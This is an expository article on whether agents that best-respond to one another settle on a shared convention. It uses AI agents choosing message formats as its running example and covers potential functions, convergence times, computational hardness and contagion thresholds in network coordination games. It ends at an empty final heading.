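# Whether Agents That Best-Respond to One Another Settle on a Shared Convention

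## Choosing a convention, and what it means for agents to settle

In game theory, a convention is one of several options that work about equally well, and each agent follows it because the others do. Driving on the right is the usual example. Software depends on many others, such as message formats, communication protocols and units of measurement. Agents can arrive at a convention without an authority imposing it, by watching what the others do and switching to whichever option serves them best. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have studied versions of this process since the early 1950s. Whether it ends, and whether it ends with everyone on the same option, depends on the payoffs and on when each agent revises its choice.

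### Three agents and a message format

Suppose three AI agents, built by different companies, have to exchange data. Each writes its messages in JSON or XML, two common text formats for structured data, and can read only the format it writes. An agent's *payoff* is a number that measures how well things go for it. In this example, it is the number of other agents it can communicate with. A *profile* lists every agent's current choice. In the profile (JSON, JSON, XML), the payoffs are 1, 1 and 0.

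A *best response* is the choice that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others are choosing. The third agent's best response in that profile is JSON, which raises its payoff from 0 to 2. The first agent gains nothing by switching, since it would only trade one partner for another. After the third agent switches, all three use JSON, each has a payoff of 2, and any agent that changed format would drop to 0. A profile in which every agent is playing a best response is a *pure Nash equilibrium*, or stable outcome, where "pure" means that each agent picks a definite option. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents may also randomise, but *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2019) points out that a pure equilibrium may not exist.

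The third agent's move is a one-step *improvement path*, a sequence of profiles in which one agent at a time switches to something better for itself. If a path ends because no agent can do better, the final profile is a stable outcome. With these payoffs no path has more than one step, but in other games a path can continue forever.

These agents react to the current profile without planning ahead or trying to steer one another. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, similarly defends equilibrium as the steady state of a community whose members grope short-sightedly towards maximising behaviour.

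All-JSON and all-XML are both stable and equally good, so either could serve as a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the classic analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969. A regularity in a recurrent situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Each person must also prefer that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. The same preference would have to hold for some rival regularity, which makes the convention arbitrary. Lewis's requirement is stronger than Nash equilibrium because an agent using JSON must prefer that the last holdout use it too, besides preferring to use it itself.

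Lewis added that all of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, but this requirement has been criticized. Tyler Burge's counterexample, also recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one. Burge argued that they follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists.

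Economists define a convention less strictly. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, calls it "an equilibrium that everyone expects" when there is more than one equilibrium. His earlier paper, *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), drops common knowledge entirely and shows how a group with only a little rationality can learn to coordinate. In that paper, a convention is a state in which the agents' whole memory of recent play consists of the same equilibrium and each would lose by deviating from it, so they stay there as long as they make no mistakes. This behavioural definition is the useful one for agents that only react to what they observe, so a *shared convention* here means a stable outcome in which all agents choose the same option.

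### Four things "convergence" can mean

The weakest useful claim is that, from some date onwards, the players repeat a single profile. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, describe this as one of two senses of convergence in the older literature on learning. In the models they review, that profile must be a Nash equilibrium.

The agents need not settle on a shared convention. Suppose the third agent gets a bonus of 3 for using XML, because the rest of its software already does, and the other two get a bonus of 0.5 for using JSON. Then (JSON, JSON, XML) yields payoffs of 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The third agent would get only 2 by switching to JSON, and either of the others would get only 1 by switching to XML alone. So no agent switches, and the formats stay split. All-XML is also stable and would leave every agent better off, with payoffs of 2, 2 and 5, but they won't reach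 it from the split, because neither JSON agent gains by switching alone.

Stopping at a shared convention is therefore a stronger result, and probably what most people understand by agents "converging on a standard". Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) aimed for this result in *Emergence of social conventions*. They treated conventions among artificial agents as restrictions on the agents' choices, and gave an update rule that, in certain circumstances, guarantees that all the agents accept one.

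A theorem may instead concern averages. Suppose two agents have no bonuses, one uses JSON and the other XML, and both revise at the same moment. Each switches to the format the other has just abandoned, and they swap again in every later round. Over time each uses JSON half the time, which matches the equilibrium where both agents pick a format by tossing a coin. But these two agents never understand each other, while coin-tossing agents would do so in half of all rounds.

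*Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) notes that under some learning rules, period-by-period choices often cycle so that their average converges to equilibrium but the choices themselves never approach it. Fudenberg and Kreps object to counting this as learning an equilibrium, because the players' beliefs converge but their strategies do not, and an observer would see correlations in the actions of players who choose independently. This objection seems decisive for agents that need to read each other's messages now.

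The remaining possibility is that agents follow a shared convention most of the time. Agents that occasionally make mistakes cannot settle permanently, because a run of errors will eventually dislodge them. Bokrantz, in an essay on Young's model, explains that Young therefore examined which states keep a positive probability as mistakes become very rare. Every such state is a convention, and according to *The Evolution of Conventions*, the agents typically play a single coordination equilibrium almost all of the time over the long run. Occasional breakdowns can still happen, and the result does not specify how long agents take to first reach a convention.

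### Who revises, and when

The *schedule* is the rule or accident that decides which agents revise their choices at each step. If indifferent agents keep their current choices, a stable outcome is stable under any schedule, but whether agents reach one can depend on the schedule.

Improvement paths assume that agents revise one at a time. The two mismatched agents then coordinate in a single step, because whichever moves first joins the other, who then has no reason to move. If both revise at once, with the same payoffs, they swap formats every round and never match. The original three agents still coordinate when they all revise at once, because in any split exactly one of them wants to switch. Four agents can fail to coordinate. If two agents use each format, each has one partner and would have two by switching if the others stayed put, so all four switch and remain split two against two.

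The most general schedule lets any subset of the agents revise at each step, and it includes the other two schedules as special cases. Whether the agents settle can then depend on how the subsets are chosen. If each of the two mismatched agents revises independently with probability one half, exactly one of them moves in half of the rounds on average. They therefore coordinate after an average of two rounds, but they would never coordinate if both always revised in the same round.

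The order of moves can matter even when agents take turns. In a game with the *finite improvement property*, every improvement path ends, regardless of the order in which agents move. In a *weakly acyclic* game, at least one improvement path from each profile ends at a stable outcome, but others may not. Neither property alone determines what happens when several agents move at the same time.

If there are finitely many profiles and the current profile alone determines the next one, play either stops changing or returns to an earlier profile and repeats the same loop from then on.

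### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Whether agents must settle when each benefits from what the others adopt depends on what "benefits" means, and the word is used in at least three senses.

A *positive externality* occurs when one agent's adoption of an option raises another agent's payoff. The *join-the-crowd property* means that an agent's payoff never falls when another agent switches to the option it is using. *Strategic complementarity* means that when others adopt an option, an agent's gain from switching to it rises, not just its payoff.

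A positive externality alone does not guarantee that agents will settle on a convention. A modified version of matching pennies, a standard two-player game, shows why. In the original game, each agent plays 0 or 1. Agent 1 gets +1 if the two actions match and −1 if they differ, and agent 2 gets the opposite. The modified version adds K times the other agent's action to each agent's payoff, where K is greater than 2. Each cell below lists agent 1's payoff first.

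| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 1, −1 | K − 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | −1, K + 1 | K + 1, K − 1 |

Each agent now gains whenever the other moves from 0 to 1, whichever action it plays itself, so there is a positive externality in every row and column. The smaller gain is from 1 to K − 1, which is an increase exactly when K > 2.

The agents' best responses have not changed. When agent 1 compares its two actions, it holds agent 2's action fixed, so the added term is the same for both and cancels. Agent 1 still wants to match and agent 2 still wants to differ. From (0, 0), agent 2 moves to 1, agent 1 follows, agent 2 moves back to 0, and agent 1 follows again, returning them to (0, 0). At every profile exactly one agent wants to move, so the game has no stable outcome for them to reach under any schedule.

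The modified game lacks the join-the-crowd property. If agent 2 is playing 0 and agent 1 switches from 1 to 0, agent 2's payoff falls from K + 1 to −1. The benefit comes from action 1, whoever plays it, and does not depend on the agents choosing the same action.

With exactly two options, both open to everyone, the join-the-crowd property implies strategic complementarity, at least in the weak sense that an agent's gain from switching to an option never falls when another agent switches to it. Let the options be a and b, let i and j be any two agents, and let everyone else's choices be fixed. Let D be i's payoff from a minus its payoff from b. Suppose j switches from b to a.

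- If i is on a, j has joined it, so i's payoff from a does not fall.
- If i is on b, j has left it. Were j to come back, i's payoff could not fall, so j's departure cannot have raised it. Hence i's payoff from b does not rise.

The first term of D has not fallen and the second has not risen, so D has not fallen. Agent i therefore has at least as much reason as before to choose a. The same argument applies to each further agent who switches from b to a, so the result holds for any number of switches.

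The converse is false. Suppose two agents each get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. Subtracting twice the other's action from each agent's payoff leaves incentives unchanged, by the same cancellation, so they are still complementary. But an agent playing action 1 now loses when the other joins it.

The proof fails with three options, because j can arrive at a from somewhere other than b. Suppose the third format is CSV, a plain table of values, and j moves from CSV to JSON while i uses XML. Then j has neither joined nor left i, so the join-the-crowd property doesn't limit how i's payoffs change. If i has a good converter from JSON to XML but poor native support for JSON, j's move might raise i's payoff for using JSON from 0 to 1 and for using XML from 0 to 2. In that case i has less reason to choose JSON than before, even though JSON has gained a user.

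If we assume there are no such cross-format effects, the gain from switching to JSON cannot fall when others adopt it, even with three formats. But this assumption does not restore the ordered form of complementarity behind a standard existence theorem. In that form, the options lie on a scale, and one agent's move up the scale makes any move up more attractive to the others. If the order is CSV, JSON, XML and j moves up from CSV to JSON, then moving up to XML becomes less attractive to an agent already on JSON, because JSON now has more users. Reordering the formats does not help, because one of them is always in the middle.

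### Group formation with positive externalities

Konishi, Le Breton and Weber (1997), in *Pure Strategy Nash Equilibrium in a Group Formation Game with Positive Externalities*, worked out how much more one has to assume. They use "positive externality" to mean the join-the-crowd property, and they combine it with a *no-spillover* condition, under which an agent's payoff depends only on its own option and on who else has chosen that option. In their example of a department choosing word processors, Word users welcome another Word user, while someone on a third program does not care whether a colleague moves from WordPerfect to Word.

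For two options, these assumptions guarantee that a stable outcome exists, and even a *strong* equilibrium, one from which no group of agents can jointly switch to the benefit of all its members. The proof constructs one by starting with everyone on a and moving to b the largest group whose members would all gain by moving together. It then repeats this step with the agents left on a until no such group remains. Nobody who has moved wants to return, because b has only gained members and a has only lost them. The procedure stops because there are finitely many agents.

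In the example of the three agents with bonuses, the procedure starts from all-JSON, where only the third agent gains by leaving, so it switches to XML alone. This produces the earlier split outcome, which is stable against single moves. The other two agents would then both gain by moving together, from 1.5 to 2, so the procedure moves them to all-XML. Agents who can only revise one at a time would have stayed at the split. The theorem establishes that a good stable outcome exists, but its proof reaches that outcome through coordinated moves that best-responding agents may be unable to make.

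With three options, an equilibrium may not exist. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber give a game with six agents in which payoffs depend only on how many agents choose each option (they call this *anonymity*), and each agent ranks any two options the same way whenever the two have equal numbers of users. One agent always chooses a, and two always choose c. The other three keep switching. Agents 1 and 2 start on a, and agent 3 starts on b.

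1. Agent 3, alone on b, prefers to join the pair on c.
2. Agent 1 now finds c large enough to be worth joining, and leaves a.
3. Agent 2, left on a with one companion, prefers b even on its own.
4. Agent 3 would rather be with agent 2 on b than in the crowd on c.
5. Agent 1, with c now smaller, returns to a.
6. Agent 2 follows it, and agent 3 is alone on b again.

Each of these agents benefits when others choose the same option, for every option it would consider using. The agents differ in how much they benefit from a given number of others, and that difference is enough to keep them switching options. Since the game has no spillovers, it also satisfies the option-by-option form of strategic complementarity, so that condition does not guarantee a stable outcome either.

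*Order preservation* requires that an agent who prefers x with l users to y with m users still prefers x when both groups grow by the same number. Adding this assumption to anonymity and the join-the-crowd property restores the guarantee of a stable outcome, for any finite number of options. The assumption is demanding, because the paper shows that an agent's preferences among the options it might seriously consider must then take one of two forms: either group size makes no difference, or the agent ranks options by a fixed taste plus the number of users. The bonus-plus-partners payoffs of the three agents have the second form. The proof then constructs a potential function, a single number for each profile, whose maximum is a stable outcome.

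Each of the assumptions is needed. If agents care who their companions are, there is a six-agent game with no stable outcome. If even one agent dislikes company, ordinary matching pennies is a counterexample with two agents and two options. Even when every assumption holds, a strong equilibrium may not exist. In a seven-agent example, four agents have fixed choices and the other three have three stable outcomes between them, but in each outcome some pair would gain by switching together.

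It may seem odd that guaranteeing a stable outcome takes more assumptions when agents like company than when they dislike it. When they dislike it, as drivers choosing between roads do, anonymity and the absence of spillovers are enough to guarantee a stable outcome, and a strong one. Three groups of researchers independently proved existence for this case in the mid-1990s.

The stability result still holds if the value of a larger group rises unevenly or differs from option to option, provided that this value is the same for every agent in the group and is added to each agent's private taste. For example, a format could become much more valuable when it gains its tenth user and hardly more valuable when it gains its eleventh. If agents differ in the value they put on group size, stability can fail, as another six-agent game shows. This restriction matters for software agents, because one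 that exchanges thousands of messages a day will plausibly care more about an additional partner than one that exchanges ten.

Nearly thirty years later, the same economists let agents care who their companions are and allowed effects between different options (Konishi, Le Breton and Weber 2026, *Coalitional Stability in a Class of Social Interactions Games*). An agent's payoff is its taste for an option plus a separate term for each other agent, which may be positive or negative. These terms must be symmetric, meaning that the benefit i gets from its interaction with j equals the benefit j gets from i, apart from a weight that reflects how much influence each agent has on everyone else. Every game of this kind has a stable outcome, and it may have many. Konishi and his coauthors cite a 2026 study by Dower and colleagues that found 86 in a game with 46 players and only two options.

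## Potential functions: when every sequence of improvements ends

Potential functions show that a stable outcome exists and help predict whether agents will reach one. If some number rises every time an agent improves its own payoff, agents who make such improvements one at a time can never return to an earlier combination of choices, so they must eventually stop.

The game then has the finite improvement property, which means that every improvement path ends. This applies whether agents switch to a best response when they can gain by it or take the first better option they notice. Agents must move one at a time, and someone must move whenever anyone could gain.

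### Monderer and Shapley's theorem

In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved that a finite game has the finite improvement property exactly when it has a *generalised ordinal potential*. This is a function P that assigns a number to each profile and rises whenever an agent raises its own payoff by switching.

For one direction of the proof, suppose such a P exists. Every improvement step raises P, so an improvement path can never return to an earlier profile. In a game with m profiles, a path therefore has at most m − 1 steps.

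For the other direction, Milchtaich, in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, builds a potential out of the paths themselves. Suppose that every improvement path ends. Then no path repeats a profile, since agents could otherwise go round the same loop forever, and so no path has more than m − 1 steps. Let L(s) be the length of the longest improvement path starting at profile s, and define P(s) = −L(s). If an agent improves its payoff by moving the game from s to t, then adding this step to the front of the longest path from t gives a path from s with L(t) + 1 steps. So L(s) is at least L(t) + 1, and P(t) is higher than P(s). The stable outcomes are the profiles where P is 0. (Milchtaich also defines a *weak potential*, for games in which only some paths need to end.)

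This construction is little help in deciding whether a particular game settles, because calculating L requires knowing where all the paths go. In practice, researchers look for a formula based on the payoffs and check that its value rises with every improvement.

### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Potentials differ in how closely they track the agents' payoffs. When one agent switches:

- an *exact* potential changes by exactly the change in that agent's payoff;
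- a *weighted* potential changes by that amount times a positive number, which is fixed for each agent but may differ between agents;
- an *ordinal* potential rises, falls or stays the same exactly when the agent's payoff does;
- a *generalised ordinal* potential rises when the agent gains and falls when it loses, but can do anything when the agent is indifferent.

Every exact potential is also weighted, every weighted one is ordinal, and every ordinal one is generalised ordinal. The theorem needs the weakest kind because of indifference, as this game shows:

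| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From (0, 0), agent 1 gains by moving to 1, agent 2 then gains by moving to 1, and agent 1 gains by moving back to 0. Play stops at (0, 1), because agent 2 gets 0 either way. An ordinal potential would have to rise with each of these three moves and yet be equal at (0, 0) and (0, 1), which is impossible. A generalised ordinal potential can be higher at (0, 1).

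All four kinds guarantee that improvement paths end. Exact potentials also measure the size of each gain. This helps to bound the number of steps and, when agents make random errors, to predict which stable outcome lasts.

### Agents on a network

Most agents don't exchange messages with everyone. Suppose that they form a network in which a link between agents i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, the amount each of them gains when they use the same option. The weight is the same in both directions, so wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ. Agent i also gets a private bonus bᵢ(x) for using option x. Its payoff is

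uᵢ(s) = bᵢ(sᵢ) + the sum of wᵢⱼ over every agent j that uses the same option as i.

This game has an exact potential:

P(s) = the sum of all agents' private bonuses + the sum of the weights of all matched links.

To check this, let agent i switch from x to y while everyone else stays put. The other agents' bonuses and the links between them don't change. P rises by bᵢ(y) plus the total weight of i's links to agents on y, and falls by bᵢ(x) plus the total weight of i's links to agents on x. Agent i's payoff changes by exactly the same amount.

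The proof relies on symmetry because P counts each matched link once, with a single weight that must be correct whichever of the two agents moves. The weights need not be positive, and agents may have different sets of options. Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs*, contrast these undirected networks, which have the finite improvement property, with directed ones, where a stable outcome may not exist.

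The theorem guarantees that agents stop, but where they stop can depend on who moves first. Suppose agents 1 to 4 stand in a line, with links of weight 2 between neighbours. Agents 1 and 2 get a bonus of 1 for using X, and agents 3 and 4 get a bonus of 1 for using Y. They start at (Y, X, Y, X), where no neighbours match and only agents 2 and 3 get their bonuses, so the potential is 2.

If agent 1 moves first, it gains its bonus and a match with agent 2, which raises the potential to 5. Agent 4 can then do the same with agent 3. Play stops at (X, X, Y, Y), where the potential is 8. Neither middle agent would gain by switching, since it gets 3 now and would get 2 after the switch.

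Suppose instead that agent 2 moves first. It gives up its bonus of 1 for two matches worth 4 in total, and the potential again rises to 5. Agent 4 then switches to Y, gaining its bonus and a match. All four agents now use Y, and the potential is again 8.

The starting profile allows six improvement paths, each with two steps:

| Agents that move, in either order | Final profile | Final potential | Total payoff |
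|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | (X, X, X, X) | 8 | 14 |
| 1 and 4 | (X, X, Y, Y) | 8 | 12 |
| 2 and 4 | (Y, Y, Y, Y) | 8 | 14 |

If every agent that wants to switch is equally likely to move next, the agents reach a shared convention with probability 3/4. The potential does not determine which of the three outcomes they will reach, because all three maximize it.

The potential also doesn't measure the group's welfare, because a matched link adds its weight to two agents' payoffs but only once to the potential. The split has all four bonuses and two matched links, while all-Y has two bonuses and three matched links. The potential is the same in both, but the agents' total payoff is 2 higher at all-Y.

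The three agents with bonuses for JSON and XML also fit this model, with links of weight 1. Their potential is 5 at the split (JSON, JSON, XML) and 6 at all-XML. If one of the JSON agents switches alone, the potential falls to 4.5. The agents get stuck at the split because it is a local maximum.

### Additive dyadic games

The current general form of this model is Konishi and colleagues' 2026 *additive dyadic game*, in which an agent's payoff has a separate term for each other agent. Each term can depend on both agents' options, even when those options differ, so the model can include converters between formats.

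The symmetry condition applies to each pair of options. For example, when i uses XML and j uses JSON, both must get the same payoff. A converter between the two formats meets this condition if it helps both agents equally, but not if it helps only one.

The model allows agents to be unequal only in influence, a positive number φⱼ that multiplies the benefit everyone else gets from agent j. If a gateway has influence 5, a client has influence 1 and their shared term is 1, the client gains 5 from matching the gateway and the gateway gains 1. Multiplying each agent's payoff by its own influence makes the link worth 5 to both, so the argument for networks still applies. The game therefore has a weighted potential, which changes by φᵢ times agent i's gain when i switches.

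The earlier model in *Games of Social Interactions with Local and Global Externalities* (Le Breton and Weber, 2009) lacks these differences in influence but adds a third term to the payoff, which depends on the option and on how many agents use it. To build the potential, Le Breton and Weber imagine the users of each option joining one by one and add up what each would get from this term on arrival. An agent that switches can be treated as the last to have joined both its old option and its new one, so the sum again changes by exactly what the agent gains from this term. Konishi and his coauthors note that the existence result fails if influence also varies between agents.

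Rescaling the payoffs can sometimes turn an asymmetric game into a symmetric one. Konishi and colleagues show that, with two agents and matches that count only on the same option, this works whenever both agents gain from matching or both lose. With three agents, rescaling may fail. Suppose agent 1 values a match with agent 2 at 2 and with agent 3 at 1, agent 2 values a match with agent 3 at 2 and with agent 1 at 1, and agent 3 values a match with agent 1 at 2 and with agent 2 at 1. In an additive dyadic game with such matches, multiplying the values round the triangle must give the same product in either direction, because each pair's shared term and each agent's influence appear once in both products. Here the products are 8 and 1, so the game is not additive dyadic and rescaling cannot make it symmetric.

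These agents can go on improving forever, even with only two formats. Agents 1 and 3 start on JSON, and agent 2 on XML.

1. Agent 1 leaves agent 3 and joins agent 2 on XML.
2. Agent 2 leaves agent 1 and joins agent 3 on JSON.
3. Agent 3 leaves agent 2 and joins agent 1 on XML.

Agents 1 and 3 now use the same format again, and agent 2 uses the other. Three more moves of the same kind return everyone to the starting profile. All the match values are positive, and all-JSON and all-XML are both stable. At any point the lone agent could end the cycle by joining the other two. A game can therefore lack the finite improvement property even when all agents benefit from matching one another and a shared convention is available.

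### When groups move together

A potential that tracks individual moves may not track joint ones. If several agents switch together, any new match between two of them appears twice in their combined gain, once for each agent, but only once in an exact potential, so all of them can gain while the potential falls.

An example from Konishi and colleagues has three agents, three formats and the option of staying out, which pays 0. Any two agents on the same format gain 3 each from the match, and adopting a format has a cost:

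| | Format a | Format b | Format c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| **Agent 2** | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 3** | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Suppose that agents 1 and 3 use a, for payoffs of 1 and 2, while agent 2 stays out. No agent can gain by moving alone, but agents 1 and 2 can move to b together, for payoffs of 2 and 1. Each gains 1, yet the potential falls by 1, because the new match is worth 3 to each of them but adds only 3 to the potential. Agent 3, now alone on a, drops out. Agents 2 and 3 can then improve by moving to c, after which agents 3 and 1 can improve by moving back to a. In every outcome, some group can gain by moving, even though all the agents benefit from matching.

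The double counting disappears if all the agents who move to an option together come from the same option and a match is worth the same on every option. Any matches within the group then exist both before and after the move. Konishi and colleagues prove that in games where only agents on the same option affect one another, and matches are worth the same on every option, the profile with the highest potential withstands all such moves. With two options, everyone who moves to one must come from the other, so the highest-potential profile withstands every joint move.

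This result matters only if agents can agree to switch together, as the two JSON agents would have to do to leave the split.

### How long the agents take

The finite improvement property alone gives a very weak limit on the number of steps agents take to settle. With n agents and two options each, there are 2ⁿ profiles, so 30 agents could in principle pass through more than a billion of them. An exact potential often gives a much tighter limit, because each step must raise the potential by at least the smallest possible gain.

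Suppose every link has weight 1 and each agent gets a bonus of 0.5 for one preferred option. Every gain is then a multiple of 0.5. The potential can't exceed n²/2, even if every agent has its bonus and every possible pair has a matched link, so the agents stop after at most n² steps. Ishizuka and Kamiyama (2022), in *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games*, use this kind of argument for networks with equal link weights and any number of options, and get a limit of order n² for any fixed strength of preference.

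The exact size of the bonus matters little. Bonuses of 2.01 and 2.5 both outweigh two neighbours but not three, so replacing one with the other leaves every choice unchanged. Similarly, any bonus larger than an agent's number of neighbours has the same effect as one that exceeds that number by 0.5. Very small gains therefore cannot make the path longer than order n².

Agents may need nearly that many steps. *A General Stabilization Bound for Influence Propagation in Graphs* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2020) discusses *majority processes*, in which each agent switches to whichever of two options most of its neighbours use. With the worst order of moves, some networks take almost n² steps. A well-connected agent starts with many mismatched links. When it switches, it creates new mismatches with less connected neighbours, which then switch too. The agents at the end of the chain can switch many times.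 *Stabilization Bounds for Influence Propagation from a Random Initial State* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2021) shows that majority processes can take on the order of n² steps even when every agent starts on a random option.

Agents settle faster if they ignore small advantages. If each switches only when at least 70% of its neighbours use the other option, the formula in the 2020 paper gives a worst case that grows roughly as n to the power 1.27. For 1,000 agents, that is about 6,500 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. However, such agents may stop at a profile where some could still gain a little by switching, which is not stable in the sense used here.

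A good order of moves helps even more. With two options, X and Y, agents can first switch only from X to Y until no agent on X wants to move, and then switch only from Y to X. The agents who stayed on X have no reason to leave in the second stage, because Y only loses users. Those who return to X wanted to do so when they moved, and X only gains users afterward, so they stay too. Play therefore stops after at most 2n moves. The argument works for any bonuses and for unequal link weights, as long as no weight is negative.

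When weights are unequal and agents move in an unhelpful order, they can take extremely long to settle. *Stabilization Time in Weighted Minority Processes* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2019) reports an earlier construction of a weighted majority process in which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of agents. All its weights are positive, so this is a case of pure coordination. Yet a scheduler that used the two-stage order could bring the same agents to a stable outcome in at most 2n moves.

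Exponentially long paths require weights that differ by enormous factors or by minute fractions. If all weights and bonuses are whole numbers, each step raises the potential by at least 1, so the number of steps cannot exceed the total of the weights and bonuses. *Computational Aspects of Equilibria in Discrete Preference Games* (Lolakapuri, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that best response takes only polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size, when the weights and the distances between options stay within polynomial limits. Weights that count something ordinary, such as daily messages between two agents, will probably stay within those limits.

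### Which hardness results apply to coordination

Computer scientists also ask whether any method, even one that doesn't follow the agents' own paths, can find a stable outcome quickly. In a game with a potential, this means finding a local maximum, a profile where no single agent's switch raises the potential. The complexity class PLS (Polynomial Local Search) contains problems of this type, in which a computer can quickly check whether a small change would help and find one that does. A problem is *PLS-complete* if it is in PLS and every other problem in PLS can be translated into it efficiently, so a fast method for one PLS-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PLS.

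The standard example is *local max-cut*, in which each agent chooses one of two options and gains the weight of its links to agents that choose the other option. According to *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games* (2019), finding a stable outcome is PLS-complete even if no agent has more than five neighbours, but easy if every agent has exactly three.

Local max-cut is an additive dyadic game with negative weights on matches, so the hardness result applies to the class of additive dyadic games as a whole, but not to games whose agents want to match. With two options and no negative weights, agents moving in the two-stage order reach a stable outcome in at most 2n moves.

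The same caution applies to several other results. Lolakapuri and colleagues point out that earlier hardness proofs, including those for congestion games, all gave agents some incentive to differ from their neighbours. This is true even of "network coordination games", in which the two agents on a link always receive the same payoff from it, but that payoff can be higher when their choices differ. The worst cases for these games also seem to be fragile. *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (2018) adds small random changes to the payoffs and obtains algorithms that run in polynomial or slightly longer time, provided the number of options is fixed.

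Le Breton and Weber note that finding the profile with the highest potential is NP-hard even with two options, but their argument uses max-cut and so applies only if weights can be negative. In pure coordination with two options, the task is to minimise the sum of the forgone bonuses and the weights of mismatched links. This is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. With three or more options, finding the profile is NP-hard even when all the weights are positive.

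Lolakapuri and colleagues prove hardness without using negative weights. In their model, agents want to choose options close to those of their neighbours, and some pairs of options are closer than others. The proof for weighted networks uses twelve options, each combining one of six colours with one of two labels, A or B. Two options are at distance 1 if their labels differ and at distance 2 if they share a label but not a colour. Extra agents with fixed preferences hold each original agent to a single colour, and neighbouring original agents have different colours. These neighbours can't choose the same option, so they get as close as possible by choosing different labels, which recreates local max-cut.

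The result is relevant to agents whose protocols are partly compatible, but the construction does not cover the simpler case in which two agents either match or don't. In that case, if the network is connected and no agent's private bonus exceeds the weight of any of its links, it is stable for all agents to use the same option, whichever it is. A planner could then find a shared convention without any computation, while the agents' own improvements might take a long time and end with the agents split between options.

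## Stable outcomes with several conventions, and agents that support more than one protocol

An exact potential guarantees that agents eventually stop switching, but they may not all settle on the same option. The four agents in a line could split two against two, partly because each had a private bonus for one option. Agents with identical payoffs and no bonuses can also remain split if most of their links are to agents in their own group.

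### When an agent switches

Suppose two neighbours each gain 3 if both use protocol X, 2 if both use Y, and nothing if they differ. An agent with d neighbours, a share p of whom use X, gains 3pd by choosing X and 2(1 − p)d by choosing Y. X is better when 3p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/5. An agent with five neighbours is indifferent when two of them use X and switches to X when a third adopts it.

Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, derive the general rule. If a match pays a on X and b on Y, the *adoption threshold* for X is

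q = b / (a + b),

and an agent switches to X when the share of its neighbours using X exceeds q. The better X is, the fewer neighbours it takes. If the protocols are equally good, q is 1/2 and each agent follows the majority of its neighbours.

*Contagion* (Morris, 2000) gives a formula for the threshold when agents also get some payoff from a mismatch. Let g(X) be what an agent gains by choosing X instead of Y when its neighbour uses X, and let g(Y) be what it gains by choosing Y instead of X when its neighbour uses Y. The threshold for X is g(Y) / (g(X) + g(Y)). An option with a threshold below 1/2 is *risk-dominant*: an agent prefers it when its neighbours are evenly divided. The risk-dominant option need not be the one with the highest payoff when everybody uses it.

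### How a group resists

Suppose again that the payoffs are 3 and 2, and that four agents use Y. Each is linked to the other three and to one outside agent who uses X. Only a quarter of each member's neighbours use X, which is below the threshold of 2/5, so none of the four switches. Staying on Y pays each member 6, while switching alone would pay 3. If all four switched, each would get 12.

Morris calls a group *p-cohesive* if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are in the group. The four agents are 3/4-cohesive. A group on Y can stay on Y if it is at least (1 − q)-cohesive, here 3/5, because each member then has too few neighbours outside the group to exceed the threshold for switching to X.

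Easley and Kleinberg prove that only cohesive groups can stop X from spreading. Suppose that some agents adopt X permanently, everyone else starts on Y, and X stops spreading before it reaches everyone. No agent still on Y would gain by switching, so each has at least a share 1 − q of its neighbours on Y. Those neighbours are also in the group still on Y, so that group is cohesive.

In their example of a 17-agent network, again with payoffs of 3 and 2, X starts with two agents, spreads to five more and stops at the edge of two groups that are each 2/3-cohesive. Raising X's payoff to 4 lowers the threshold to 1/3, and X then reaches everyone (agents in this example adopt X when indifferent). Persuading one agent to adopt X can also restart the spread, depending on which agent it is. In the larger group, persuading either of two agents would lead the other six members to adopt X, while persuading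 either of two others would convert nobody else.

Morris studied when X can spread from a finite group to an infinite population in which each agent has a limited number of neighbours. The largest q at which this can happen is the network's *contagion threshold*:

| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line, with two neighbours each | 1/2 |
| Square grid, with four neighbours each | 1/4 |
| Square grid with diagonals, eight neighbours each | 3/8 |
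| Hierarchy, with one superior and m subordinates each | 1/(m + 1) |

At q = 2/5, X can take over the line but neither grid. The grid with diagonals has a higher threshold than the plain one, so having more neighbours does not necessarily make spreading harder.

No network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. Easley and Kleinberg prove this by counting the links between X users and Y users. If q is above 1/2, an agent adopts X only when more of its neighbours use X than Y, so each adoption removes more of these links than it creates. A finite group of initial adopters has finitely many such links, so X stops spreading after finitely many adoptions. The count works much like a potential function, except that it falls instead of rising.

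Morris also shows that the order of moves does not affect whether X can take over, except when q exactly equals the contagion threshold. The starting positions can matter a lot. He cites a result from Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that, on the plain grid, X could take over at any q below 1/2 if a small random share of the whole population starts on it, because some of those agents will form clusters that help X spread.

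### When only shared conventions are stable

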